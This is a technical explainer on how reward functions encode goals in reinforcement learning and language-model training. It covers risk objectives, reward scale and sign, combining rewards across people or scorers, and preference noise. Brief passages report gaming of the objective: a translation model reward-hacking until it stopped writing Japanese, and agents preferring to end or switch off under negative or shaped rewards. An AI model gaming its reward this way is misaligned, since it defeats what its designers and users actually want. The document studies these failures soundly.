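The left-hand side stays the same if we swap x and c, so the right-hand side must too. This requires a(c) = 1 − k·f(c) for some constant k. If k = 0, then f(x + c) = f(x) + f(c), so f is a straight line. Otherwise, substituting the formula for a gives a(x + c) = a(x) × a(c). Only exponentials satisfy this equation, so f is an exponential utility. The first equation has the same form as the one for rewards and multipliers, with f(c) as the reward and a(c) as the multiplier.

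Another approach, *distributional* reinforcement learning, keeps the whole distribution of future returns for each state instead of one number. Marthe and colleagues show that this doesn't allow it to optimize more objectives. The method still has to choose one continuation for each state, and the distribution of future returns doesn't supply the missing information about the past.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. Dynamic programming can compute the variance of a policy's return, as Sobel noted in 1982, but it can't minimise a variance penalty. Computing CVaR generally requires the distribution of returns, which algorithms have to approximate. Marthe and colleagues proved that the approximation error grows at most quadratically with the length of the run, and they observed quadratic growth in a test on chains of up to 70 steps.

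### Tracking the accumulated return

The translation property is unnecessary if the state records how much the agent has earned so far. In an undiscounted task, the reward for each step can then be the increase in the utility of the running total. This reward is Markov in the enlarged state. For example, an owner who values cans by the square root of their number can give the robot √10 − √6 for raising its total from 6 to 10.

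With discounting, the calculation has to allow for the declining weight of later rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* uses a quantity called the *stock*, which Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011 for maximising CVaR. After each step, the rule for updating it is

new stock = (old stock + reward)/γ.

A negative stock shows how much the agent still needs to reach a target. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the can-gathering robot starts at −6 because its owner wants a return of at least 6. If it moves to Far and earns nothing, its stock becomes −6/0.9 = −6.67. It now needs a further return of 6.67, because later rewards count less.

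The same agent can also pursue different targets if its initial stock changes. If each apple gives an undiscounted reward of 1 and the agent aims to finish with a stock as close to 0 as possible, it will collect three apples when its stock starts at −3 and two when it starts at −2. In an experiment with the video game Pong, researchers got one trained agent to achieve various specific scores by changing its initial stock.

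Dividing by γ at every step changes the scale, so the method needs objectives that rank returns in the same order after rescaling. The distance from 0 has this property, but exponential utility doesn't. For endless discounted runs, the paper's guarantees also require that small changes in returns never change the objective disproportionately.

| Objective | Fixed length, no discounting, no memory | Fixed length, no discounting, with stock | Endless and discounted, with stock |
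|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Average distance from a target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average squared distance from a target | No | Yes | No guarantee |
| Probability of exceeding a target | No | Yes | Can fail |
| CVaR | No | Yes, with a search over starting stocks | Yes, with a search over starting stocks |

*Whether dynamic programming is sure to find a best policy, or one as close to the best as required.*

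The method can fail when the objective is the probability of exceeding a target, as an example from the paper shows. An agent can wait and earn nothing, or finish and earn 1, and its goal is to end with a return above 0. Waiting once doesn't reduce its chance of success, because it can still finish later and the discounted reward will still be above 0. This is true at every step, so the algorithm may choose to wait every time, and the agent then never finishes.

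Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) avoid some of these restrictions by storing the accumulated discounted return and the current discount as two separate numbers, which lets them handle any continuous, increasing utility. This includes exponential utility with discounting, since the current discount determines how far the strength of risk aversion has fallen.

The main drawback of tracking past rewards is a much larger state space. If each of 20 steps can add one of two rewards, a discounted total may have more than a million possible values. Marthe and colleagues accept that this tracking extends what dynamic programming can do but call the resulting algorithms much more computationally demanding in practice. For CVaR, the designer must also choose a range of starting stocks to search, and the right range varies by task.

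Adding memory also doesn't make CVaR satisfy independence. A search over starting stocks can find the policy with the highest CVaR, but the expected utility for the threshold it selects may rank the other policies incorrectly, as the fixed b did for the variance penalty.

### Judging risk at every step

So far, each objective has judged the distribution of the whole return once, from the start of the run. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) contrasts such *static* objectives with *recursive* ones, which apply a risk measure at every step to what is still to come. With exponential utility, the recursive rule is

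value now = reward + γ × certainty equivalent of the next state's value.

The strength λ stays the same at every step, so an agent with λ = 0.1 will take the sure 5 over the even chance of 11 or 0 whenever it faces the choice, and will plan to do so whatever the delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* traces an approach of this kind to Porteus (1975) and develops learning algorithms for it. The paper leaves open how well the resulting policies perform under the static objective.

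The drawback of this consistency is that the recursive value depends on when uncertainty is resolved, as well as on the distribution of returns. Suppose an agent will receive 20 in two steps' time if a coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, and has no decisions to make in the meantime. The coin toss can happen during the first step or the second. The distribution of returns is the same either way, so with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1 the static certainty equivalent is about 5.13 in both cases. But the recursive value is 4.86 if the toss happens in the first step and 4.59 if it happens in the second, so the recursive agent would give up some reward to learn the result sooner.

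Some people do want to know early, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. Koopmans had separated the value of a consumption programme into the value of today's consumption and the value of the rest. Kreps and Porteus (1978) extended this to lotteries that unfold over time, in which people may care about when uncertainty disappears as well as about the final probabilities. But a designer who cares only about the distribution of total return should not use the recursive rule just because it is easier to optimise.

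Recursive preferences can also depend on the past. In Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, a person's attitude to risk may change with wealth or habits, and the problem is to find the least that the state has to remember. Two histories can share a state if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- The person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows.
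- They still meet these conditions after any common next step.

Haskell proves that, for runs of limited length, no smaller addition to the physical state allows these preferences to be calculated recursively. Haskell also gives conditions under which dynamic programming on the enlarged state finds an optimal policy. If the owner's utility strictly increases with the total number of cans, the enlarged state contains the robot's location and its total so far, but not the order in which it collected the cans.

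This test is stricter than Pitis's, which groups histories together whenever they lead to the same ranking of policies. Under exponential utility without discounting, a robot with 6 cans and a robot with 10 rank all future plans the same way, so Pitis's test groups them together. Haskell's test separates them if the cans already collected count towards the owner's utility, because the owner is not indifferent between having 6 and having 10. So an agent may need less memory to choose well than its owner needs to judge how well it has done.

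## What the size, sign and differences of rewards mean

Suppose again that an owner judges policies by expected return alone. Skalse and Abate proved that the reward changes that preserve the policy ordering are positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution. If one of these changes can make a true statement about reward numbers false, the statement is about the particular numbers chosen rather than the goal.

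### Which statements pass the test

The table applies the test to the can-gathering robot. The second column doubles every reward. The third shapes the original reward with the earlier potentials of 10 at Near, 20 at Far and 0 at End.

| Quantity | Original | Doubled | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected return from Far | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Reward for collecting at Far, divided by reward for collecting at Near | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
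| Expected return of going far, minus that of collecting at once | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Position of collecting at once between shuttling (0) and going far (1) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Far is no longer worth 10 after either change. After shaping, a negative reward does not necessarily mean a bad step, since collecting the big pile earns −10 and is still the best action at Far.

If one step's reward is twice another's, it stays twice as large when every reward is doubled, but shaping can change the ratio. If the potential is 1 at Near and 0 elsewhere, the big pile earns 10 and the small pile earns 5. If the potential at Near is −4 instead, both piles earn 10. Shaping can also change the difference between rewards. The big pile originally earns 4 more than the small one, but it earns 6 less after the shaping in the table.

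Even specialists are tempted to read rewards in these ways. One practitioner in the study by Muslimani and colleagues wrote that "it is very hard to just look at the reward function and guess".

The policy ordering determines expected returns up to a choice of zero and unit. Ratios of differences between expected returns don't depend on that choice, so they pass the test. The 0.83 in the last row, which is the break-even probability we found earlier, is such a ratio, so it is a property of the goal.

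We can also make meaningful statements about single actions. The *advantage* of an action in a state is the expected return of taking it and then following a given policy, minus the expected return of following the policy from that state. Suppose the robot's policy is to toss a fair coin at Near to choose between collecting and moving, and always to collect at Far. At Near, collecting has an expected return of 6 and moving has 7.2, so the policy's expected return is their average, 6.6, and the advantages are −0.6 and +0.6. After shaping, the two actions have expected returns of −4 and −2.8, the average is −3.4, and the advantages are unchanged.

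Shaping never changes an advantage, for the same reason that it never changes regret. Redistribution doesn't either, and scaling multiplies every advantage by the same positive number. All three therefore preserve the sign of an advantage and the ratio of two advantages under the same policy. For a robot that goes far, collecting at Near has an advantage of −1.2 and moving back from Far has an advantage of −3.52, so the second mistake is about 2.9 times as bad as the first. This comparison is probably what people want to know when they ask how much a step matters.

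Whether an action is a mistake depends on the policy and the environment as well as the reward. Collecting at Near is a mistake for a robot that would otherwise go far, but it has an advantage of +6 for one that would otherwise shuttle. A higher chance of a breakdown can also make collecting at Near the better action.

### When zero and sign acquire a meaning

Adding a constant to every reward can change the goal if runs can end. The agent receives 0 forever after a run ends, and the constant isn't added to those zeros, so it shifts the other rewards relative to them.

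In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study a theoretical agent whose probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. They prove that the agent behaves as if death led to a state with a reward of 0 forever, even though its design doesn't specify that reward. The agent therefore avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and it can get a positive reward by living, but seeks death if its rewards are all negative.

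For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that gets 0.4 at every step has a return of 4 if it lives and 0 if it dies, so it prefers to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward before death, the return from living falls to −6 and the return from death is still 0, so the agent prefers to die. If we also subtracted 1 at every step after death, the return from death would be −10 and the agent would again prefer to live.

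Designers can make this mistake without noticing. In imitation learning, a program infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and *DERAIL* (2020) reports that many such programs wrongly give terminal states a value of 0. The agent then prolongs the run if the inferred rewards are positive and ends it early if they are negative.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both effects in a set of small navigation tasks. With positive rewards, agents failed to learn any of the tasks, and every run lasted until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end the run. In a task with several ways to end, negative rewards produced shorter runs but fewer successes than rewards that could take either sign.

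*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the same bias and mentions adding an offset to the rewards as a remedy that leaves the best policy unchanged. But an offset can change the best policy when runs can differ in length, as the example of the can-gathering robot showed.

Even when runs can end, the sign of a single reward needn't mean anything, because shaping is still possible. It does mean something if the robot can switch itself off in any state and we set the reward for switching off to 0. Shaping adds −Φ(s) to the reward for switching off in state s, so this reward stays at 0 only if Φ(s) is 0. That rules out shaping, and the policy ordering then determines the expected reward for each action up to the choice of unit. A positive expected reward means that taking the action and then switching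 off is better than switching off now.

A designer who forgets this can change which behavior is best. Suppose we apply the shaping from the table but leave the reward for switching off at 0. Collecting at Far earns −10, so a robot that gets there should switch off instead. Moving to Far and switching off has an expected return of 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, which is now the most the robot can get, so the best policy never picks up a can. Switching off would have to earn −10 at Near and −20 at Far to keep the original goal.

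Preferences over partial histories fix the zero for much the same reason, since doing nothing is one of the histories the owner compares.

### Adding rewards from two people

Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot that can do one of four jobs. Ann and Ben each have a reward function, and the expected returns are as follows.

| | Fetch cans | Mow the lawn | Water the plants | Stay in the shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
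| Ann | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The totals are 10, 6, 5 and 0, so the robot should fetch cans. But doubling Ben's rewards changes none of Ben's preferences, and then mowing wins by 11 to 10. Nothing in either person's preferences says which total is right. (The zeros do no harm here. If both rewards have the same discount factor, adding two shaped rewards gives the original sum, shaped by the sum of the potentials.)

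So we also need to choose a unit, and there are several proposals. The table gives the totals under four of them, with staying in the shed set to 0 in each row.

| Choice of unit | Fetch cans | Mow the lawn | Water the plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's range is 1 | 1.00 | **1.10** | 1.00 |
| Each person's standard deviation over the four jobs is 1 | **2.38** | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| Mowing instead of staying in the shed is worth 1 to each | **10** | 2 | 1 |
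| A coin toss between cans and plants, instead of the shed, is worth 1 to each | 2.0 | **2.2** | 2.0 |

The first rule is *relative utilitarianism*. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) lists three axiomatic justifications for it. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) adds a practical one, that nobody can dominate the total by reporting very large numbers.

Its main weakness is that irrelevant options can change the result. Suppose the robot could also drive over Ben's flowers, which is worth −5 to Ben and 0 to Ann. Nobody wants this, but adding the option doubles Ben's range and so halves the weight of his other preferences. Fetching cans then beats mowing by 1 to 0.6, measured from the shed.

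The second rule equalises the variance. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord showed that, under rather strong assumptions of ignorance, this gives everyone equal voting power, meaning an equal chance of changing the outcome. The paper objects that someone may expect to lose by the arrangement, as Ben does here. Fetching cans gives him nothing, while tossing a coin with Ann for the right to choose the job would be worth 2.5.

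The rule's result also depends on how we list the options. If we count two equally good routes for fetching cans as separate jobs, Ann's standard deviation rises, Ben's falls slightly, and mowing wins 2.25 to 2.11.

The last two rules follow *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, in which Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for a change that everybody likes and count it as the same gain for each person. They show that Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash rule, which maximises the product of people's gains, differ only in which common unit they use.

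This explains the disagreement but does not settle it. Ann and Ben both like each of the two reference changes in the table, yet the two changes favour different jobs. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that choosing among such units requires further economic or ethical considerations. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest making an extra unit of consumption count equally for everyone at the poverty line. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins objected to comparing utilities between people at all.

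Money can also mislead as a common unit. In an example from Caradonna and Raines, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and the richest spends most of its income on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. If we measure each household's loss in money at fixed reference prices, the total loss is 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, so taxing the second is better. If we count equal proportional losses of consumption equally, the totals are 0.65 and 0.88, so taxing the first is better. The households' preferences are the same in both calculations. Caradonna and Raines reject the first calculation because no common unit of the kind they use could produce it.

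### Adding rewards from several models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on several scores at once. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each prompt and adds up each response's scores. It then subtracts the group's average total from each response's total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely.

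If the scores vary by different amounts, the one that varies most has the most influence on the training signal. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the scores are uncorrelated, each score's correlation with the training signal is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one score accounts for 91% of the total variance.

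Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, using one score for accuracy and one for readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese.

| Model | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | – |
| Scores added as they are | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
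| Scores normalised separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

*The last column gives the verdicts of another language model, which judged overall quality.*

They call this failure reward hacking. It was a failure in the sense that nobody wanted the result, but the second model did best on the sum it was trained to maximise. The fault lay in the reward, which treated a point of readability as worth a point of accuracy.

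Their remedy is to normalise each score separately before adding. Changing the zero or unit of any score then has no effect, which helps when the scores come from models with arbitrary scales. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method and reports better results than with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding.

However, normalising is also a choice of unit. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalising each score separately turns a designer's weight of w into a weight of w/σ on the original score, where σ is that score's standard deviation. Because σ depends on what the model currently writes, the weights on the original scores drift during training. Separate normalising also discards the scores' original relative sizes, which the designer may have chosen on purpose. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement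 Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) therefore divides all the components by one common number, which keeps their ratios.

More elaborate corrections can produce larger errors. Olaleye and colleagues remove the overlap between correlated scores so that the model doesn't get credit twice for the same improvement. With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format and a correlation of 0.98, the correction gives effective weights of 2.94 and −2.01 on the normalised scores. The negative weight rewards the model for getting the format wrong, and in a mathematics experiment the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They conclude that the right method depends on what the designer intends the weights to apply to.

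Choosing the weights well may not be enough. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. They had more success when they gave the easy reward only to responses that had passed a threshold on the hard objective. In these cases the weights describe the goal correctly, but the model fails to learn to reach it.

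### What rescaling and clipping do to learning

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the goal or affect the choices made by the simplest learning methods. If an agent keeps a separate estimate for each action, starting from 0, doubling the rewards doubles every estimate, so the agent makes the same choices.

Neural networks are more sensitive to scale. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that doubling the values a network has to predict eventually quadruples the updates to its lower layers, because the errors and the top layer's weights both double. Across 57 Atari games with unmodified scores, the typical size of an update varied by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single step size suited them all. *Muesli* (2021) tested one learning method on two Atari games and found that performance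 fell quickly as the scale of the advantages grew. With limits on the advantages used in each update, scales from a thousandth to a thousand made almost no difference.

An earlier, cruder solution was to clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which does change the goal. If we clip the can-gathering robot's rewards, both piles earn 1. Going to the far pile is then worth 0.72 and collecting at once is worth 1, so the robot should no longer make the trip.

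Van Hasselt and colleagues saw the same effect in the game Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points and a pellet earns 25. After clipping, each earns 1, and the agent pursued ghosts no more than pellets. They replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that rescales the network's targets as it learns and adjusts the top layer so that the rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions. The agent then learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

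Learning from the actual score doesn't always lead to a higher score. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent shot the mothership to reach the next level quickly, while the agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more points. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than about a dozen seconds away.

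Comparing the two methods over all 57 games again requires a common unit, and van Hasselt and colleagues used the gap between a human's score and a random player's in each game. On that scale, Pop-Art's mean improvement was 34%, but its median was 0.4%.

Rescaling can also change the goal if the factor isn't the same everywhere. GRPO divides by a different standard deviation for each prompt, so two responses that score 0 and 1 end up with −0.71 and 0.71, as do two that score 0 and 2. Prompts on which the scores barely differ therefore count as much as prompts on which they differ greatly, which changes how the method ranks models overall. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that this is harmful when the scores are noisy and close together, because it magnifies the noise. In an experiment with a learned reward, leaving out the division improved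 the quality and variety of the responses.

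## How noisy choices and entropy-regularised training give meaning to the reward scale

Doubling every reward does not change how policies rank by expected return, so a designer who needs only that ranking can choose any unit. Under two common training practices, the unit is no longer arbitrary. If a designer learns the reward from people's choices, the inconsistency of those choices sets the unit. If training also penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point, the unit affects which policy is best.

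### Rewards from inconsistent choices

People who compare the same two options repeatedly don't always pick the same one. The *Bradley–Terry model*, the usual tool for learning rewards from comparisons, assumes that the chance of choosing A over B is

1/(1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)])).

The odds of choosing A over B are then e^(β[r(A) − r(B)]), so the logarithm of the odds is β times the difference in reward. The number β measures how consistently people choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose it half the time, and as β grows they choose it almost every time. At β = 1, a reward difference of 1.10 gives a 75% chance of choosing the better option, and a difference of 2.20 gives 90%.

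At β = 2, differences of 0.55 and 1.10 would give the same two percentages. Choices therefore determine only β times the difference, and developers usually set β to 1. The noise then sets the unit of reward, because a difference of 1 means that people choose the higher-reward option 73% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model by adding random noise to each comparison, with the scale of the noise fixed at 1. *Utility Engineering* (2025) instead uses normally distributed noise to fit utilities to language models' choices, and gives each outcome its own variance.

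The zero point of the reward scale is still arbitrary because the formula contains only differences. If people compare only responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt. People comparing clips of behaviour could be judging partial return or regret, and the formula doesn't determine which.

We can test the model because it implies that log-odds add up. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, they must choose A over C 90% of the time. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that a reward can reproduce all the choice frequencies exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of options. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, violate this condition by more than sampling error can explain.

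People can also differ in consistency. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a separate β, which is negative for someone who systematically picks the worse option. Fixing the size of the largest β fixes the unit. But reversing the sign of the reward and of every β leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so we can't tell from the data whether most annotators are reliable or systematically pick the worse option. The method assumes that most are reliable, and in simulations where this was true it found the right sign about 99% of the time.

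### Noise and lotteries can disagree

Utility differences inferred from noisy choices may not match those inferred from choices between lotteries. Suppose the robot's owner has vNM utilities of 1 for the big pile, 0.8 for the small pile and 0.3 for a day in the shed. The owner can tell at a glance that ten cans are better than six, but finds it harder to weigh cans against a day without wear on the robot. The owner might then choose as follows.

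| Choice | Picks the first | Difference by noise (β = 1) | Difference by lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pile or shed | 75% | 1.10 | 0.5 |
| Big pile or small pile | 90% | 2.20 | 0.2 |
| Big pile or shed | 96.4% | 3.30 | 0.7 |

Measured by choice noise, the step from the small pile to the big one is twice as large as the step from the shed to the small pile, but measured by lotteries it is less than half as large. The mistake matters when the robot faces a gamble. If the shed has a learned reward of 0, an even chance of the big pile or the shed is worth 1.65, more than the small pile's 1.10. But the owner's utilities are 0.65 for the gamble and 0.8 for the small pile, so the robot should not take the gamble.

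The log-odds in the table add up exactly, so no test on sure outcomes would reveal the problem. The vNM axioms don't exclude this owner either, because they concern what the owner prefers, not how often the owner chooses the less preferred option.

The two measures agree if the log-odds are the same multiple of the difference in vNM utility for every pair. Choices between lotteries can test this. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula, with expected reward in place of reward, also predicts how often the owner picks one lottery over another. The owner then picks the lottery with the higher expected reward more than half the time. If we count the more frequent choice as the preference, the reward is a vNM utility. By the uniqueness theorem, it can differ from any other vNM utility for the same preferences only in its zero and unit.

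Xing explains why a single β is a doubtful assumption. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are the difference in value multiplied by the attention the comparison receives, plus a possible default leaning. A choice near 50–50 can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people notice. At the other extreme, Whitfill and Slocum note that people would almost always reject a response with an obvious spelling error or one with dangerous medical advice, so under the Bradley–Terry model, fixing either flaw counts as an equally large improvement.

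Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, three responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But if the three comparisons are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total share of wins. B's total is 40% + 88% = 128% and A's is 60% + 60% = 120%, so B ranks first. More votes of the same kind don't help, because the percentages themselves are misleading.

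Even when attention is uniformly low, the number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

### Training with a penalty for moving away

Developers of language models rarely maximise a learned reward on its own. They start from a *reference policy*, π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and maximise

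expected reward − T × divergence from π_ref.

The divergence of a policy π is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that π produces. It is 0 if π equals π_ref and positive otherwise. T, the temperature, sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers call it β, which invites confusion with the β above.) For each prompt, the best policy gives a response y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/T)/Z,

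where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = T·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + T·log Z. If we put this into the objective, it becomes

T·log Z − T × divergence of π from π*.

Only the last term depends on π, and the objective is highest when that divergence is 0.

The reward therefore reweights the reference policy by a factor of e^(r/T), so doubling the reward squares the factor. Suppose T = 1 and the reference policy gives response A 20% of the time and response B 80% of the time.

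| Reward for A | Reward for B | Tilt towards A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1.10 | 0 | 3 | 43% |
| 2.20 | 0 | 9 | 69% |
| 6.10 | 5 | 3 | 43% |

Adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing, because Z absorbs any constant for the prompt.

If developers learn the reward with β = 1 and train with T = 1, the tilt towards A equals the odds that people choose A over B. At T = 0.1, the tilt is those odds to the tenth power, so a 75% preference, which is odds of 3 to 1, becomes a tilt of 59,049. Distracted annotators give odds closer to even, so the trained model stays closer to its starting point even though their values haven't changed.

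### Several steps

In a task with one step, an *entropy* bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability evenly, is equivalent to a penalty for departing from a reference policy that gives every response the same probability. With several steps, the agent also takes later bonuses into account. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for runs of fixed length, there is a single best policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T). Q is the action's reward plus the best value attainable afterwards, including bonuses.

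The same formula works for the can-gathering robot. With γ = 0.9 and T = 1, the robot at Near sets out 77% of the time and collects 23% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises the first figure to 92%. The odds of setting out rise from 3.4 to 11.0, slightly less than the square of 3.4, because the later entropy bonuses don't double.

Shaping still leaves the policy unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) studies rewards for states and actions and sets T to 1, since we can't tell the temperature apart from the scale of the reward by observing behaviour. Two such rewards then lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by what amounts to potential shaping. Fixing the reward of one action in every state removes this freedom, as it did for the robot that can switch itself off.

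We can therefore learn far more from one policy here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the best policy shows only which actions are best. The logarithms of the policy's probabilities can even serve as the reward. For the robot, these are −1.48 for collecting at Near, −0.26 for moving from Near and −0.04 for collecting at Far. Collecting at once has an expected return of −1.48, and going to Far has −0.26 − 0.72 × 0.04, or about −0.28. The difference is 1.2, the same as under the original reward. This works only if the robot randomises in this way. If its errors had another source, its choices would mislead us just as the distracted owner's do.

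### Why this is compatible with the uniqueness of utility

Doubling the reward can change a regularised agent's best policy, even though the utility theorem allows any positive unit. The theorem applies to agents that rank lotteries by expected utility alone, whereas a regularised agent's objective also includes the divergence, weighted by T. Doubling the reward but not T makes the reward count for more relative to the divergence. Doubling both doubles the whole objective, so the best policy stays the same.

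*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* concludes that the scale of a learned reward and the strength of the penalty matter only through their ratio, so searching over both is redundant. It also notes that a claim about the "right" temperature has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the reward.

A developer can also avoid the issue by limiting the policy's average divergence instead of fixing T. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) studies this version, which maximises expected reward subject to that limit. Doubling the reward doubles the T that meets the limit, so the policy doesn't change. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the policy either, but rewards for all prompts must use the same unit because one limit covers them all.

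### Axioms for entropy-regularised policies

The penalty also breaks the independence axiom, which requires a mixture of two equally good actions to be as good as either one. Suppose the agent gets an entropy bonus with T = 1. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin then scores log 2 (about 0.69) more than taking either for certain.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, July 2026) addresses this by separating chance from choice. The agent faces an ordinary lottery when the environment determines what happens, but being able to choose may be worth more than having the same probabilities imposed from outside. Pitis therefore keeps all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but applies them only to lotteries over deterministic plans. Rewards and multipliers then follow as in Pitis's earlier theory, provided that the agent averages over chance in the same way when the next state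 offers it a choice.

Two further axioms apply where the agent chooses, and each has a part about probabilities and a part about value.

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference in their values. An action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- *Monotonicity.* A better action has a higher probability. Improving an action never lowers the value of having the choice.

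With at least three actions, these axioms imply that probabilities are proportional to e^(Q/T) for some positive T. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two actions' probabilities when their values differ by d. The ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c is the ratio of a to c, so

ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

Only exponentials satisfy this equation and increase with d.

The parts about value then determine what a choice is worth. Pitis builds up a set of three actions by adding them in different orders and requires the total to be the same. It follows that removing an action with probability p costs −T·log(1 − p), and that the value of the choice is

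T·log(e^(Q₁/T) + e^(Q₂/T) + …).

This equals the average value of the actions plus T times the entropy. For example, if T = 1 and three actions each have a value of 0, the choice among them is worth log 3, or 1.10. Removing one action reduces this to log 2, or 0.69, and the loss of 0.41 equals −log(1 − ⅓).

So the axioms derive the entropy bonus instead of assuming it. But the derivation depends heavily on the condition linking probability to lost value, and Pitis acknowledges that the value of choosing is a premise of the theory. That premise looks doubtful when options are near-copies. Suppose a language model can give one distinctive response or any of ten paraphrases of another, and all eleven are equally good. The policy gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability. By the formula above, the choice is worth 2.40 with all ten paraphrases and only 0.69 with one, although the other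 nine add nothing new. Pitis recommends grouping similar options in such cases.

Reward multipliers above 1 cause another problem for an agent that randomises, because it will sometimes take an action it should avoid. In Pitis's example, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a multiplier of 0.5, and a risky action has a reward of −25 and a multiplier of 2. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 20. But if T is above about 2.6, the equation for the agent's value has no finite solution. Doubling the rewards would raise this limit to about 5.2, so whether the agent's value is finite depends on the reward scale. Pitis's horizon continuity axiom excludes such cases.

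The axioms don't determine T, and they don't justify the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons of two options. With only two actions, any increasing function of the difference in value satisfies the condition on ratios.

### Asking people how much better

One way to learn how strongly people prefer one response to another is to ask them. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the best model using only data on which response is better for each prompt, because two people who agree on all of those comparisons can still prefer different models.

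They asked five labellers their question about willingness to pay and collected over 25,000 answers. Each item took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. They then compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, with a version that fits the stated amounts.

| Measure | Comparisons only | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model the labeller preferred (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
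| The same, where the two methods disagreed (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Gave the preferred response to new prompts | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are the best evidence, because labellers judged the models directly. They could do this because the two models in each case differed on only three prompts. The other rows come from full training runs and are consistent with the same explanation, that using amounts directs training towards the improvements that matter most and away from style. With simulated preferences, the version that used amounts reached a 50% higher average reward.

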